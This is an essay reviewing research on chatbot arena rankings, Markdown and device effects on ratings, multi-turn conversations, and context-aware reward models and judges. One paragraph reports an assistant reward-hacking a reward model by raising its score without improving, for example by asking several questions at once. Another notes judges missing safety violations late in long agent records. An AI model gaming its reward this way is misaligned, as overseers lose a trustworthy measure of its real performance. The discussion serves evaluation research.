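Scale AI considers most voters casual users because about 60% had done three or fewer comparisons. They are still an unusual group, since all of them signed up with a data-labelling company and some may have brought habits from paid rating work.

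Longer answers won much more often. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The figures don't add up to 100%, presumably because of ties. Since 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, these answers probably differed in substance as well as length.

Scale AI used a form of style control to adjust the ranking for length, Markdown and loading time, separately and together. A model's rank is one more than the number of models that clearly beat it, so several models can share a rank. The table shows five of the 13 models.

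| Model | No adjustment | Markdown only | Length only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

Some models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, didn't consistently use Markdown when Scale AI requested answers through the API, and these models tended to rank lower. Adjusting for Markdown helped o3 most. That adjustment alone cut the number of models clearly ahead of o3 from eight to four. It also raised o4-mini's score, but not enough to change its rank.

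With all three adjustments, o3 returned to ninth place, because the adjustments for length and loading time had the opposite effect. The result also depends on which other models are in the ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* follow-up post of November 2025 ranks 22 models. In that ranking, the full adjustment moved o3 from 17th to 11th, o4-mini from 20th to 17th, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 12th.

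### Why some models sent plain text

OpenAI had chosen plain text deliberately. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer, the company's reasoning models avoid Markdown in the API unless the developer's instructions begin with "Formatting re-enabled". This is a sensible default for a model whose answers may go to a program that can't display Markdown. The phrase may not always have worked. On the day o3 and o4-mini came out, a developer reported in the forum thread *`o3` / `o4-mini` Restore Markdown Formatting* that both models still wrote plain text with it.

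Scale AI didn't ask the models for Markdown and used their answers unchanged. It calls the formatting problem a "potential confounder" and plans to study it further. The Showdown ranking reflects how people judged o3's plain answers in a window designed to display formatted ones. In a text message, where Markdown headings would appear as raw hash signs, people might have preferred o3's answers. A developer of a text-message service therefore can't tell from the ranking which model would serve its users best.

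The adjustment may also miss formatting that voters can see. Scale AI counts Markdown elements, but Willison noticed that o3-mini, a related model, typed the bullet character "•" instead of Markdown's asterisk. Voters could therefore see a list that the count misses. In some programs, the items could also run together into a paragraph, because Markdown doesn't always preserve single line breaks.

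There is no sign that formatting explains much of the gap between GPT-5's default version and GPT-5 Chat, the non-reasoning version used in ChatGPT. In the November ranking, the default version ranked 18th before adjustment, while GPT-5 Chat ranked third. Plain formatting could have contributed to this gap if OpenAI's rule about Markdown also applied to GPT-5, but the default version ranked 19th after the full style adjustment. Scale AI also asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with its rivals, and GPT-5 lost to 11 of 12 opponents across 846 comparisons.

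The API's answers can also differ from those in the company's own product. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how models' protective advice varies between settings, collected 30 answers per condition. Claude's typical answer was 2.9 times as long in the text interface as in the voice interface, and Gemini's and Grok's were 9.2 times as long. GPT's answers were about the same length in both. A ranking based on API output may therefore compare answers that users of the products would never receive.

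### What arenas and annotation platforms document

To separate the effect of display from a voter's taste, researchers would need to know what was on each voter's screen. Scale AI's report gives no breakdown by device or screen width.

LMArena released a rebuilt site when it announced that it was becoming a company. Users had described the old site as "janky" and "laggy", especially on phones or at busy times. The new one improved mobile support and separated the two answers more clearly. So some people had been using the arena on phones, and people who voted before and after the change saw the answers displayed differently.

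Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists 11 changes from May to October 2026, none of them about Markdown, screen width or phones. The site has meanwhile grown much larger, and Arena now reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. In July 2026, it introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of those votes. The changelog doesn't specify whether these reward models receive raw Markdown or something closer to what the voters saw.

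In *FlagEval-Arena*, Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese arena that they adapted for smartphones and promoted on the social media apps WeChat and Douyin. Many of its visitors probably vote on phones, but the published analysis doesn't compare them with visitors on computers.

The buttons shown to raters may change the labels they give. FlagEval-Arena lets voters choose between "better" and "much better", while LMArena offers only one degree of preference. Voters declared a tie or rejected both answers 15% of the time on FlagEval-Arena and 36% of the time in a sample from LMArena. Zheng and colleagues think the extra buttons are the most likely reason, though the two sites also have different users and models.

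Labels also rarely record how quickly an answer appeared on the rater's screen. On Showdown, answers that took longer to load tended to do better, and Scale AI suggests that voters may associate a wait with careful thought. But FlagEval-Arena's users strongly preferred models that answered quickly. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), participants were most comfortable when text appeared at about their own reading speed. These findings could all be true, since waiting for an answer to start is different from watching it appear too fast to read.

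Companies that hire annotators could control which device they use, but most recruitment platforms make this difficult. Of the crowdsourcing platforms considered in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), only Prolific lets a customer specify whether participants must use a phone, a tablet or a computer. On the other platforms, a developer building a phone assistant would have to find another way to recruit phone users.

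### The same answers, read or heard

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people rate the same answer differently when it is displayed as raw Markdown instead of formatted text. *Generative UI* comes close, finding that raters preferred Markdown answers to answers without Markdown by 81.1% to 1.1% on 92 arena prompts. But the answers without Markdown were written as plain text, so the result can't show how people would react to stray hash signs and asterisks.

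Those raters also preferred a web page that a model had built for the prompt over a Markdown answer, by 82.8% to 13.9%. The pages could include images and interactive tools, so the two formats differed in more than layout. The raters also didn't have to wait for the pages, which can take a minute or two to generate.

The closest controlled experiment compares reading with listening. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) converted pairs of answers to 100 PRISM prompts from text to speech. They randomly assigned participants to read or hear the answers and rate each from 1 to 100. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and each answer had about nine ratings in each form.

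Going by average ratings, readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Longer answers earned higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. In a follow-up where people also heard the earlier conversation, length had almost no effect. Listeners can't skim or see how long an answer is, which may explain why length affected their ratings less.

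Two groups of readers wouldn't always agree either, so the 53% should be compared with how often they would. Broukhim and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.74 for the average reading scores and 0.81 for the average listening scores, where 1 is perfect. If the difference between two answers' scores were equally reliable and followed a bell curve, two groups that both read or both listened would pick the same winner a little under 80% of the time. The true rate could be lower, because the reliabilities also reflect differences between prompts, which don't help to choose between two answers to the same prompt.

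In a separate statistical test, raters' preference for one answer over the other changed between reading and listening by more than chance would explain. The direction of the change differed between prompts, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount for speech would not be enough to correct for it.

Listeners and readers also explained their choices differently. Listeners used words such as "user" and "help" more often, and readers used "detail" and "response" more often. The winning response changed 68% of the time for prompts that made sense only with the previous message, compared with 35% for prompts that stood alone. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume that preferences collected from text apply to speech. This is relevant to the smart speaker with the 500-word answer about antibiotics, but it is weaker evidence about two screens that both show text.

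### Phones and computers

Research on search engines offers some evidence about the effect of the rater's device. In *Study of Relevance and Effort across Devices*, Verma, Yilmaz and Craswell (2018) collected judgments of documents from people on phones and on computers. The two groups agreed most about whether a document was relevant, and less about whether it was useful or made the information easy to find. People on computers tended to spend longer on documents that were irrelevant, unhelpful or difficult, and to examine them more closely.

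Verma and colleagues recommend collecting relevance judgments on computers but measuring effort separately on each device. A preference label combines judgments of relevance and effort. A nurse can probably tell on either a computer or a phone that an answer is about antibiotics, but finding the sentence she needs may take much more scrolling on the phone. Preferences between two correct answers may therefore depend more on the device than relevance judgments do.

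Length is the most likely source of such differences. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes a study of search results on phones in which web page extracts of two or three lines worked best and longer ones weren't especially useful. That limit doesn't transfer directly to chat answers, which have to do more than help someone choose a link.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked readers' gaze and mouse movements and found that they paid the most attention to the early text of a chatbot's answer. With longer answers, people spent more of their time near the beginning and progressed more slowly. If a voter on a phone stops reading before the end of a long answer, the label partly reflects how good the first few screens were.

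Phones may also change how people compare two answers, because a narrow screen may have to show them one after the other instead of side by side. Broukhim and colleagues showed answers one at a time in both forms, and participants rated the second answer slightly higher. Randomising the order prevents this effect from favouring one model overall, but it can still make individual labels wrong.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

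A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to three groups of raters. One group would see formatted text on a computer, another formatted text on a phone, and the third raw Markdown. Random assignment would ensure that the groups didn't differ systematically in taste or expertise. Some pairs should contain the same words with and without Markdown, to isolate the effect of formatting. Others should come from existing preference datasets, to measure how many real labels would change.

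The test would also need to repeat each condition with new raters. Suppose two groups on computers agree on the winner for 80% of pairs, and so do two groups on phones, but a computer group and a phone group agree on 70%. The 10-point drop is then a reasonable estimate of how much the device matters.

If Markdown won 70% of comparisons on computers and 60% on phones, the researchers would need about 360 independent judgments on each device to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if the same people judged many pairs, or if they wanted to know which kinds of prompt were affected.

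Researchers could run the same test on model judges, giving them the raw text in one condition and a screenshot in another. If the screenshots brought the models' verdicts closer to those of people who saw the same screens, part of the apparent bias in model judges would come from showing them something different from what people saw.

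## Do judgments of single questions carry over to longer conversations?

The antibiotics question may be only the start of a conversation. The user can ask for more detail after a three-sentence answer in plain language, or for a summary after a 500-word one. A judge who compares only the two opening answers doesn't see these follow-ups. How much that matters depends on how often conversations continue and whether answers preferred in isolation also work well later in a conversation.

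### How long are real conversations?

Most arena votes concern a single exchange of one message and one reply. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena, and only 15,552 came after more than one exchange. In Search Arena, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues counted 5,103 single-exchange comparisons out of 7,000.

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most conversations in the chat logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M also had only one exchange. People who share their chats publicly seem to pick longer ones. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examined about 88,000 shared conversations from ShareGPT and found that only a little more than a quarter ended after one exchange.

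| Collection | What it contains | Conversations with one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Compar:IA | Arena votes | 89% |
| Search Arena | Arena votes | 73% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chats from an arena's site | 67% |
| WildChat | ChatGPT log | Over 60% |
| ShareGPT | Chats that users chose to share | 28% |

Conversation length also varies by product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined a sample from *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of shared chats, and found a median of three exchanges for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but one for Perplexity, an AI search engine.

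Counting conversations understates how often a model has to answer in the middle of one. Suppose 60 of 100 conversations have one exchange and the other 40 have five. The one-exchange conversations make up 60% of the total but contain only 23% of the answers (60 of 260).

Jin and colleagues' data shows the same thing. They recruited 1,058 people to chat with a model about tasks of their own choosing, and the median conversation had four exchanges. About 25% of the users' messages opened a conversation and another 12.5% made a new request, while 57% extended or built on an earlier task. About 38% of messages therefore resembled the isolated questions that arenas mostly collect. That share is probably higher in ordinary use, because these participants had set aside ten minutes per task and were also writing down their thoughts.

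Some preference data covers longer conversations. HUMAINE requires at least three turns, SEAL Showdown places its comparisons inside ongoing chats, and HelpSteer3's annotators read the earlier messages. Developers can also train on example answers from longer conversations. According to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), 95.5% of the examples in the Tulu dataset have one exchange, while most of those in SmolTalk have several.

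No one appears to have published a count of how many preference labels include a system prompt. *ShareChat* compares chat datasets by number of turns, length and language, but not by system prompt. The main fields that LMArena listed for its 140,000 votes don't include a system prompt.

### What a judgment of one answer leaves out

A judge who can't ask a follow-up question has a reason to prefer the answer that covers every possible reader. Suppose 30% of people who ask about antibiotics want a 500-word answer and the rest need only 50 words. An assistant that starts with 50 words and adds the other 450 on request gives people 185 words on average, though 30% of them have to send one more message. An assistant that always writes the long version gives everyone 500. But when a judge compares only the opening answers, the short one looks incomplete. The model judge that Zhang and colleagues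 tested showed this tendency by favouring answers that covered several interpretations over requests for clarification.

A judge can also reward an answer for repeating what the user already knows. If someone has just read how antibiotics work and asks "What about viruses?", a one-sentence answer is probably enough. A judge who sees only that question may prefer a fresh introduction to the subject.

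Even the full conversation may not show what the user thought of the previous answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a user preparing for a trip got a standard checklist. They privately noted that it was generic and overlooked the conference they were travelling to, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown.

Preferences about style may change as a conversation goes on. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in single-exchange votes, but 7.4% higher odds in longer conversations. For two otherwise evenly matched models, the one with more bold text would have a 57% chance of winning in a single exchange and a 52% chance in a longer conversation.

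Users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the drop in the effect of bold text doesn't show that people lose interest in it as they read more. The study's measure may also explain part of the drop. It counts bold passages across everything a model has written so far, so the same lead in bold passages is a smaller share of the total in a long conversation. Vocabulary variety, which the study measures as a proportion, had an effect that barely changed.

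Preference labels collected without a system prompt don't reflect a developer's instructions about audience and form. A hospital might tell its assistant to write for nurses, in plain text, in no more than three sentences. Someone voting in a chatbot arena may prefer a 500-word answer with headings, and may be right about their own needs. But training a reward model on that vote gives it no example of an instruction that should reverse the preference.

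### The same task at once or in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on longer conversations. It split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces that together contained the same information. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

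Each model attempted the task in three forms: the original instruction, all the pieces as a list in one message, and the pieces spread over several messages. In the last form, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The team ran 15 models ten times on every instruction in every form, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. These are the average scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

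| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, spreading the pieces over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. Putting the same pieces in one message kept scores at about 95% of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations. Laban and colleagues note in the paper's 2026 ICLR conference version that a model could attempt an answer after every message, and only its best attempt counted.

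The models became much less consistent in longer conversations. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile) on the same instruction. Scores in the good runs fell by about 16%, and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to around 50 points.

The models often wrote a complete answer before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer when they received new facts. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In a follow-up on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the information one piece at a time. A final message that restated every piece raised this to 76.6. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the same list opened the conversation, so the earlier exchanges still lowered its score by about 14 points.

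Judgments of single questions seem to carry over to longer conversations when the task divides into independent parts. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they got it all at once.

The experiment provides little evidence about preference labels, because it didn't use any. Most scores came from running code or checking answers against a reference, and the experiment didn't compare models trained on different kinds of label. You'd expect models to answer too early if training rewards a complete reply to every message, but the example answers used in training could produce the same habit.

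Laban and colleagues expect losses to be larger in real conversations, because their simulated user never changed its mind or gave up, and always eventually supplied everything the model needed. But real users can point out a wrong assumption as soon as they see it.

### Repeats on newer models

The study received an award, though the committee had discussed concerns about its dated models (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

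Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models. On a 100-point scale, splitting the instruction across a conversation lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 13.7 points, Grok 4.5's by 16.4 and GPT-4o's by 19.3. Grok scored highest when it got the whole instruction at once, but its score fell more than Luna's, so a ranking based on complete instructions doesn't reliably show which model's score will fall least when the instruction is split.

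Li and colleagues then tested whether the models' own earlier replies had lowered their scores. They replayed the users' messages but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the models write their final answers again. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but scores rose 22 points on commands to other software and fell 13 points on code.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 157 conversations where the model had failed a task it could do from the full instruction. In 48% of these, at least one replacement led to success. Some of those successes must be luck, since a typical conversation allowed about six attempts. Still, an early reply can affect whether a later one succeeds, and a judge who votes on the early reply can't yet see that effect.

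Losses are smaller when models look up facts. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models with document search on 750 questions that each required several facts. Revealing the question in pieces lowered answer quality by an average of 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages and 16.3% when it used only the latest one. So part of the loss can come from the search system, and preference labels for the model's answers would not fix that part.

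### Training on single exchanges

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether preferences carry over, by training Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, on single exchanges and testing it on longer conversations. The test puts a question at the end of a conversation of up to eight related questions. A GPT-4.1 judge then compares the model's answer with an answer to the same question asked alone, written either by an older GPT-4 model or by the tested model itself.

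The table shows how often Olmo's answer won. In the last column, 50% would mean that Olmo answers equally well in both settings.

| Training | Asked alone, against GPT-4 | Late in a conversation, against GPT-4 | Late in a conversation, against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 23.9% | 10.0% | 30.1% |
| Single-exchange preferences | 42.8% | 37.4% | 35.0% |
| Plus 10,000 conversations cut to one exchange | 50.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
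| Plus the same 10,000 at full length | 44.9% | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| Plus 20,000 at full length | 44.7% | 43.4% | 44.2% |

Preferences about single exchanges carried over well to longer conversations. Training on them raised Olmo's win rate late in a conversation from 10.0% to 37.4%, most of the total improvement. Adding 10,000 longer conversations increased its score against itself by 5.9 points, while adding the same conversations cut to one exchange increased it by 3.9. So about two-thirds of the gain came from having more data and one-third from longer conversations.

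This is encouraging for single-exchange labels, but the test is easy for them because every question made sense without the earlier messages. It doesn't measure how well a model handles a follow-up such as "What about viruses?" Graf and colleagues also created the added preferences by assuming that a stronger model's answer was better than a weaker model's, rather than by asking people or judges.

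Among newer models, GPT-5.2's answers late in a conversation beat its own stand-alone answers 47.6% of the time, and GPT-5 Chat's did so 40.2% of the time. Some of the shortfall from 50% may come from how the answers were judged. The judge's instructions come from AlpacaEval, a test of single questions, and this comparison doesn't correct for length, so a model that sensibly avoids repeating itself could lose to its own longer stand-alone answer.

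Other studies disagree about how much longer conversations add. *AIR* built preference pairs from both single questions and longer conversations, and found that the longer ones improved scores on the second question of MT-Bench, a two-question test, by only 0.7 points. *MUSIC* (2025) suggests that the usual format of preference labels limits what a reward model can learn from them. In standard datasets, the two conversations in a pair are identical until the last reply. *MUSIC* added pairs that differ in several replies, and the resulting reward model agreed more often with strong model judges about whole conversations, without getting worse on single exchanges. This doesn't show that the reward model would also agree more often with users.

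A model may already be able to answer well and only need to learn when to wait. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait until they had every part of an instruction, then answer as they would have if it had come all at once. This closed much of the performance gap between instructions given in parts and those given whole, without any new examples of correct answers. Laban's tests would show such an improvement, but a judge comparing first replies might well prefer the model that answers immediately.

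Training on whole conversations doesn't by itself correct a flawed reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), an assistant learned from conversations with a simulated user, and a reward model scored each reply in view of the earlier ones. The assistant still found ways to raise its score without improving. Some of these, such as asking several questions at once, had also appeared in single-exchange training, so rewards for follow-up questions can be exploited too.

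### Can judges follow a long conversation?

Labels for longer conversations are useful only if the judge can take in the earlier text. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four model judges on pairs of answers that depended on a supplied text. Most did well when the text was under 1,000 tokens, but at 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. One scored 0% on a reasoning task at 128,000 tokens. Because that is so far below chance, it probably reflects failures to give a verdict in the required format, which the researchers also observed.

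These were long documents rather than chats, and the judge models are now old. Ordinary conversations are also usually shorter. Even the eight-question conversations that Graf and colleagues wrote had at most about 4,700 tokens. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which tests judges on records of AI agents at work, found that accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000. Judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long record if the earlier steps had gone well.

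Newer judges seem to handle conversations of ordinary length. For *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), one of the researchers checked a GPT-5 judge's verdicts on answers from real multi-turn conversations and agreed about quality in 74 of 80 cases. This is only one person's opinion, and not the user's, but the agreement is far higher than the results on long documents would suggest.

Some biases don't depend much on conversation length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged medical conversations of two to eight turns, and every model favoured its own conversations at every length. The bias didn't consistently grow or shrink as conversations got longer.

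### Short conversations and satisfied users

Chat logs give some support to single-exchange labels. If more than 60% of WildChat conversations end after one reply, a label for that reply covers everything the model did in them. Longer conversations don't necessarily mean that an earlier reply failed, either. In Jin and colleagues' data, only about 5% of users' messages retried or varied an earlier request.

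A conversation can end because the user is satisfied or because they have given up, and a log of messages doesn't show which. The labels also affect conversation length, because an assistant trained to cover everything in its first reply will get fewer follow-up questions, even from people who would rather have read 50 words and asked a follow-up.

No published study appears to have tested whether the answer that wins a single comparison also leaves the user more satisfied at the end of the conversation. SEAL Showdown comes close, but its users always continue from the winning answer, so it has no conversations that continue from the losing one. A study could test this by continuing from the losing answer in a random sample of cases and asking all users at the end whether they got what they needed.

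Until someone does this, the typical length of a product's conversations is a reasonable guide to whether single-exchange labels suit it. They probably suit a search assistant such as Perplexity, where the median shared conversation has one exchange. They are riskier for a tutor or a coding assistant, whose users often reveal what they need over several messages.

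## Do reward models and judges use context when they get it?

A judge given the whole conversation, or a full description of the user, can still score the answers as if it had neither. Experiments since 2024 suggest that models use context fairly well when it is a short statement of what the answer should do. They do much worse when they have to infer that from a system prompt, a long profile or a record of the user's past choices. Newer models handle short statements better, but as of 2026 they still struggle with profiles and histories.

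*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes splitting each judgment into two steps. In this approach, called context-aware preference modelling, a model first chooses a context, such as "the user is a pharmacology student", and then judges which answer is better in that context. The approach draws on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between value judgments that hold under all circumstances and those that further facts could overturn. The paper argues that most preference labels are the second kind.

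### Misjudging a context and guessing the wrong one

Splitting the judgment also splits the error. Let Δ be the average advantage of answer A over answer B among everyone who might have typed the prompt. For each context z, let p(z) be the share of those people who are in it, and Δ_z the advantage of A for them. Then

Δ = Σ_z p(z) Δ_z

The model has its own estimates of both quantities, written with hats, so its estimate of the advantage is

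Δ̂ = Σ_z p̂(z) Δ̂_z

Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract Σ_z p(z) Δ̂_z. The terms regroup as

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ_z p(z) (Δ_z − Δ̂_z) + Σ_z Δ̂_z (p(z) − p̂(z))

The size of a sum is never more than the combined sizes of its parts, which gives the bound:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The sum before the plus sign is the error from misjudging a known context. The sum after it is the error from guessing the wrong mix of contexts, and a wrong guess adds more error where the model predicts that the choice of answer matters more.

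Suppose 70% of people who ask about antibiotics are beginners, for whom the short answer is better by 2 units, and 30% are students, for whom the long answer is better by 3. On average, the long answer is worse by 0.5. A model that judges both groups correctly but treats them as equally common will rate the long answer better by 0.5 and choose wrongly. Its estimate is off by 1, entirely because of the wrong proportions (0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1). A model that has the right proportions and judges beginners correctly will also choose wrongly if it overestimates the students' gain from the long answer as 5 units instead of 3, because it will then rate the long answer better by 0.1 on average.

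If the user is in one specific context c and the model guesses ĉ, the bound becomes

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

Mistaking a nurse for a pharmacist is therefore harmless if the model would prefer the same answer, by the same margin, for both.

The bound holds for any numbers, so it can't show that either error is small in practice. It also takes average benefit as the target, while ordinary reward models rank answers by Borda count. It is useful because it suggests an experiment in which the model gets the correct context, so any remaining mistakes are mistakes of judgment.

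### Pairs of answers that trade places

That experiment requires cases where the context determines which answer is better. When Pitis and colleagues began, the only public dataset that gave a context for each preference was a poor test, because the same answer was usually better with or without the context. On that dataset, the reward model UltraRM scored 88.8% without the context and 91.0% with it.

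They therefore built what they call reasonable preference reversal datasets. Each prompt comes with two good answers and two contexts, and a different answer wins in each context. For example, one prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer about nutrition and history wins if the criterion is verified nutritional facts and historical data, while the answer about sales and supply chains wins if the criterion is the economic impact on the food industry. A model that ignores the context can't tell which answer wins, so it should score about 50%.

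A second version replaces each criterion with a scenario. One student is writing the essay for a nutrition class and another is preparing for a business competition. The judge has to work out from the scenario what a good essay would contain, which is closer to what real context requires.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, scenarios and answers for prompts from UltraFeedback, then filtered out its own weak examples. That left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Pitis and colleagues checked 100 labels based on criteria and 100 based on scenarios, without seeing the intended winner, and agreed with 97% and 95% of them respectively. They had aimed for clear cases, which made the test fairly easy.

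The table also includes Multifaceted Bench, a separate test in which the context is a system prompt. "Mistral RM" is an ordinary reward model, and the row below it shows the same model after further training, mostly on reversal pairs.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
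| Mistral RM, trained on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Even reward models without specific training for this task got most of the criteria right. Every model without this training did worse with scenarios, and worse still with system prompts.

The 98.5% may overstate the model's general skill, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs and the model could have learned GPT-4's habits as well. The rise from 67.9% to 78.7% on system prompts is better evidence, because the model wasn't trained on that dataset.

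Some of the shortfall on system prompts may come from the test rather than the judges. Pitis and colleagues made those comparisons by pairing answers to the same question that came with different system prompts. An answer written for one system prompt may suit the other just as well, and the dataset wasn't designed for such comparisons. But accuracy rose to 86.3% when the team added training data from the same source, so models without that training had missed something learnable. GPT-4 Turbo was also at a disadvantage because it rated each answer separately in whole numbers, and the team broke its ties at random.

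The reversal data leaves out some important differences between users. GPT-4's instructions ruled out criteria about "level of detail" or "simplicity" as too superficial, and asked it to avoid pairs of direct opposites. But a ten-year-old and a pharmacology student want different levels of detail and simplicity, so a model could score 98.5% on this test and still give the 500-word answer the higher score for both.

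*RewardAnything* (2025) calls such judges principle-following reward models and defines them as models that score an answer using a prompt and a principle written in ordinary language, including principles that are new to them. But standard reward models still do poorly with system prompts. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can rank answers by how well they follow instructions. On a scale where random ordering gives zero, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had a rank correlation with the correct order of 0.153 for single questions and 0.039 when the instructions were in a system prompt. If a hospital wrote "plain text, three sentences, for nurses" in its system prompt, such a model would be almost no help in finding answers that comply.

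### Telling the judge to rate at random, or backwards

A harsher test is to supply a criterion that should erase or reverse the usual preference. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 arena votes and added one of two such criteria. The nonsense criterion called for nonsensical answers and random ratings, so a judge that followed it should match the original vote half the time. The negative criterion called for examples of bad answers and higher ratings for poor responses, which should bring the match rate well below half.

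| Model | No criterion | Nonsense | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Mistral RM, trained on reversals | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

UltraRM's agreement with the votes barely fell in either case, so it apparently can't use a criterion that reverses what "good" means. It can use one that picks out a feature of one answer, since it had scored 87.6% with ordinary criteria.

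GPT-4 Turbo matched 49.8% of the votes, which is about what random ratings would produce, but it would also score about 50% if it gave both answers the lowest rating and the tie was broken at random. The nonsense criterion is also unclear because it calls for both nonsensical answers and random ratings, and a judge that followed only the first instruction would favour the worse answer. The version of Llama 3 70B without instruction training may have done this, since it matched only 28.9% of the votes.

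The negative criterion is easier to interpret. If GPT-4 Turbo had reversed every verdict, its agreement would have been 28.0%. Its actual agreement was 39.3%, so it reversed most of them. The model trained on reversals stopped agreeing with the votes but didn't learn to reverse them. It did much better on the other dataset, where its agreement fell to 29.3%.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) reports a similar experiment with worse results, but with a weak judge. The small model Qwen2.5-7B decided whether medical answers met criteria that clinicians had written. When the criterion was reversed, the verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% of answers by a Llama model. Some unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because another small model wrote the reversed criteria and a vague answer might fail both versions.

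In a companion test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed in only 37.7% of 493 cases. This judge was bad at the task in general, so its results are weak evidence of whether judges neglect criteria in particular.

Capable judges can also react to features of a criterion that shouldn't matter. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rating scale but kept each level's definition, then converted the scores back. A judge that followed the definitions would give the same scores, apart from random variation. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the reversal never improved agreement with the original scores. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on three of the benchmarks.

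### Guessing the criterion, or the person

These tests all supply the context. Pitis and colleagues also tested a guessed context by having GPT-4 read each arena prompt with its two answers and write the criterion that most people would probably apply. Giving the trained model this criterion raised its agreement with the votes only from 77.2% to 78.1%. The small gain isn't surprising, because GPT-4 based its guess on text the trained model had already seen.

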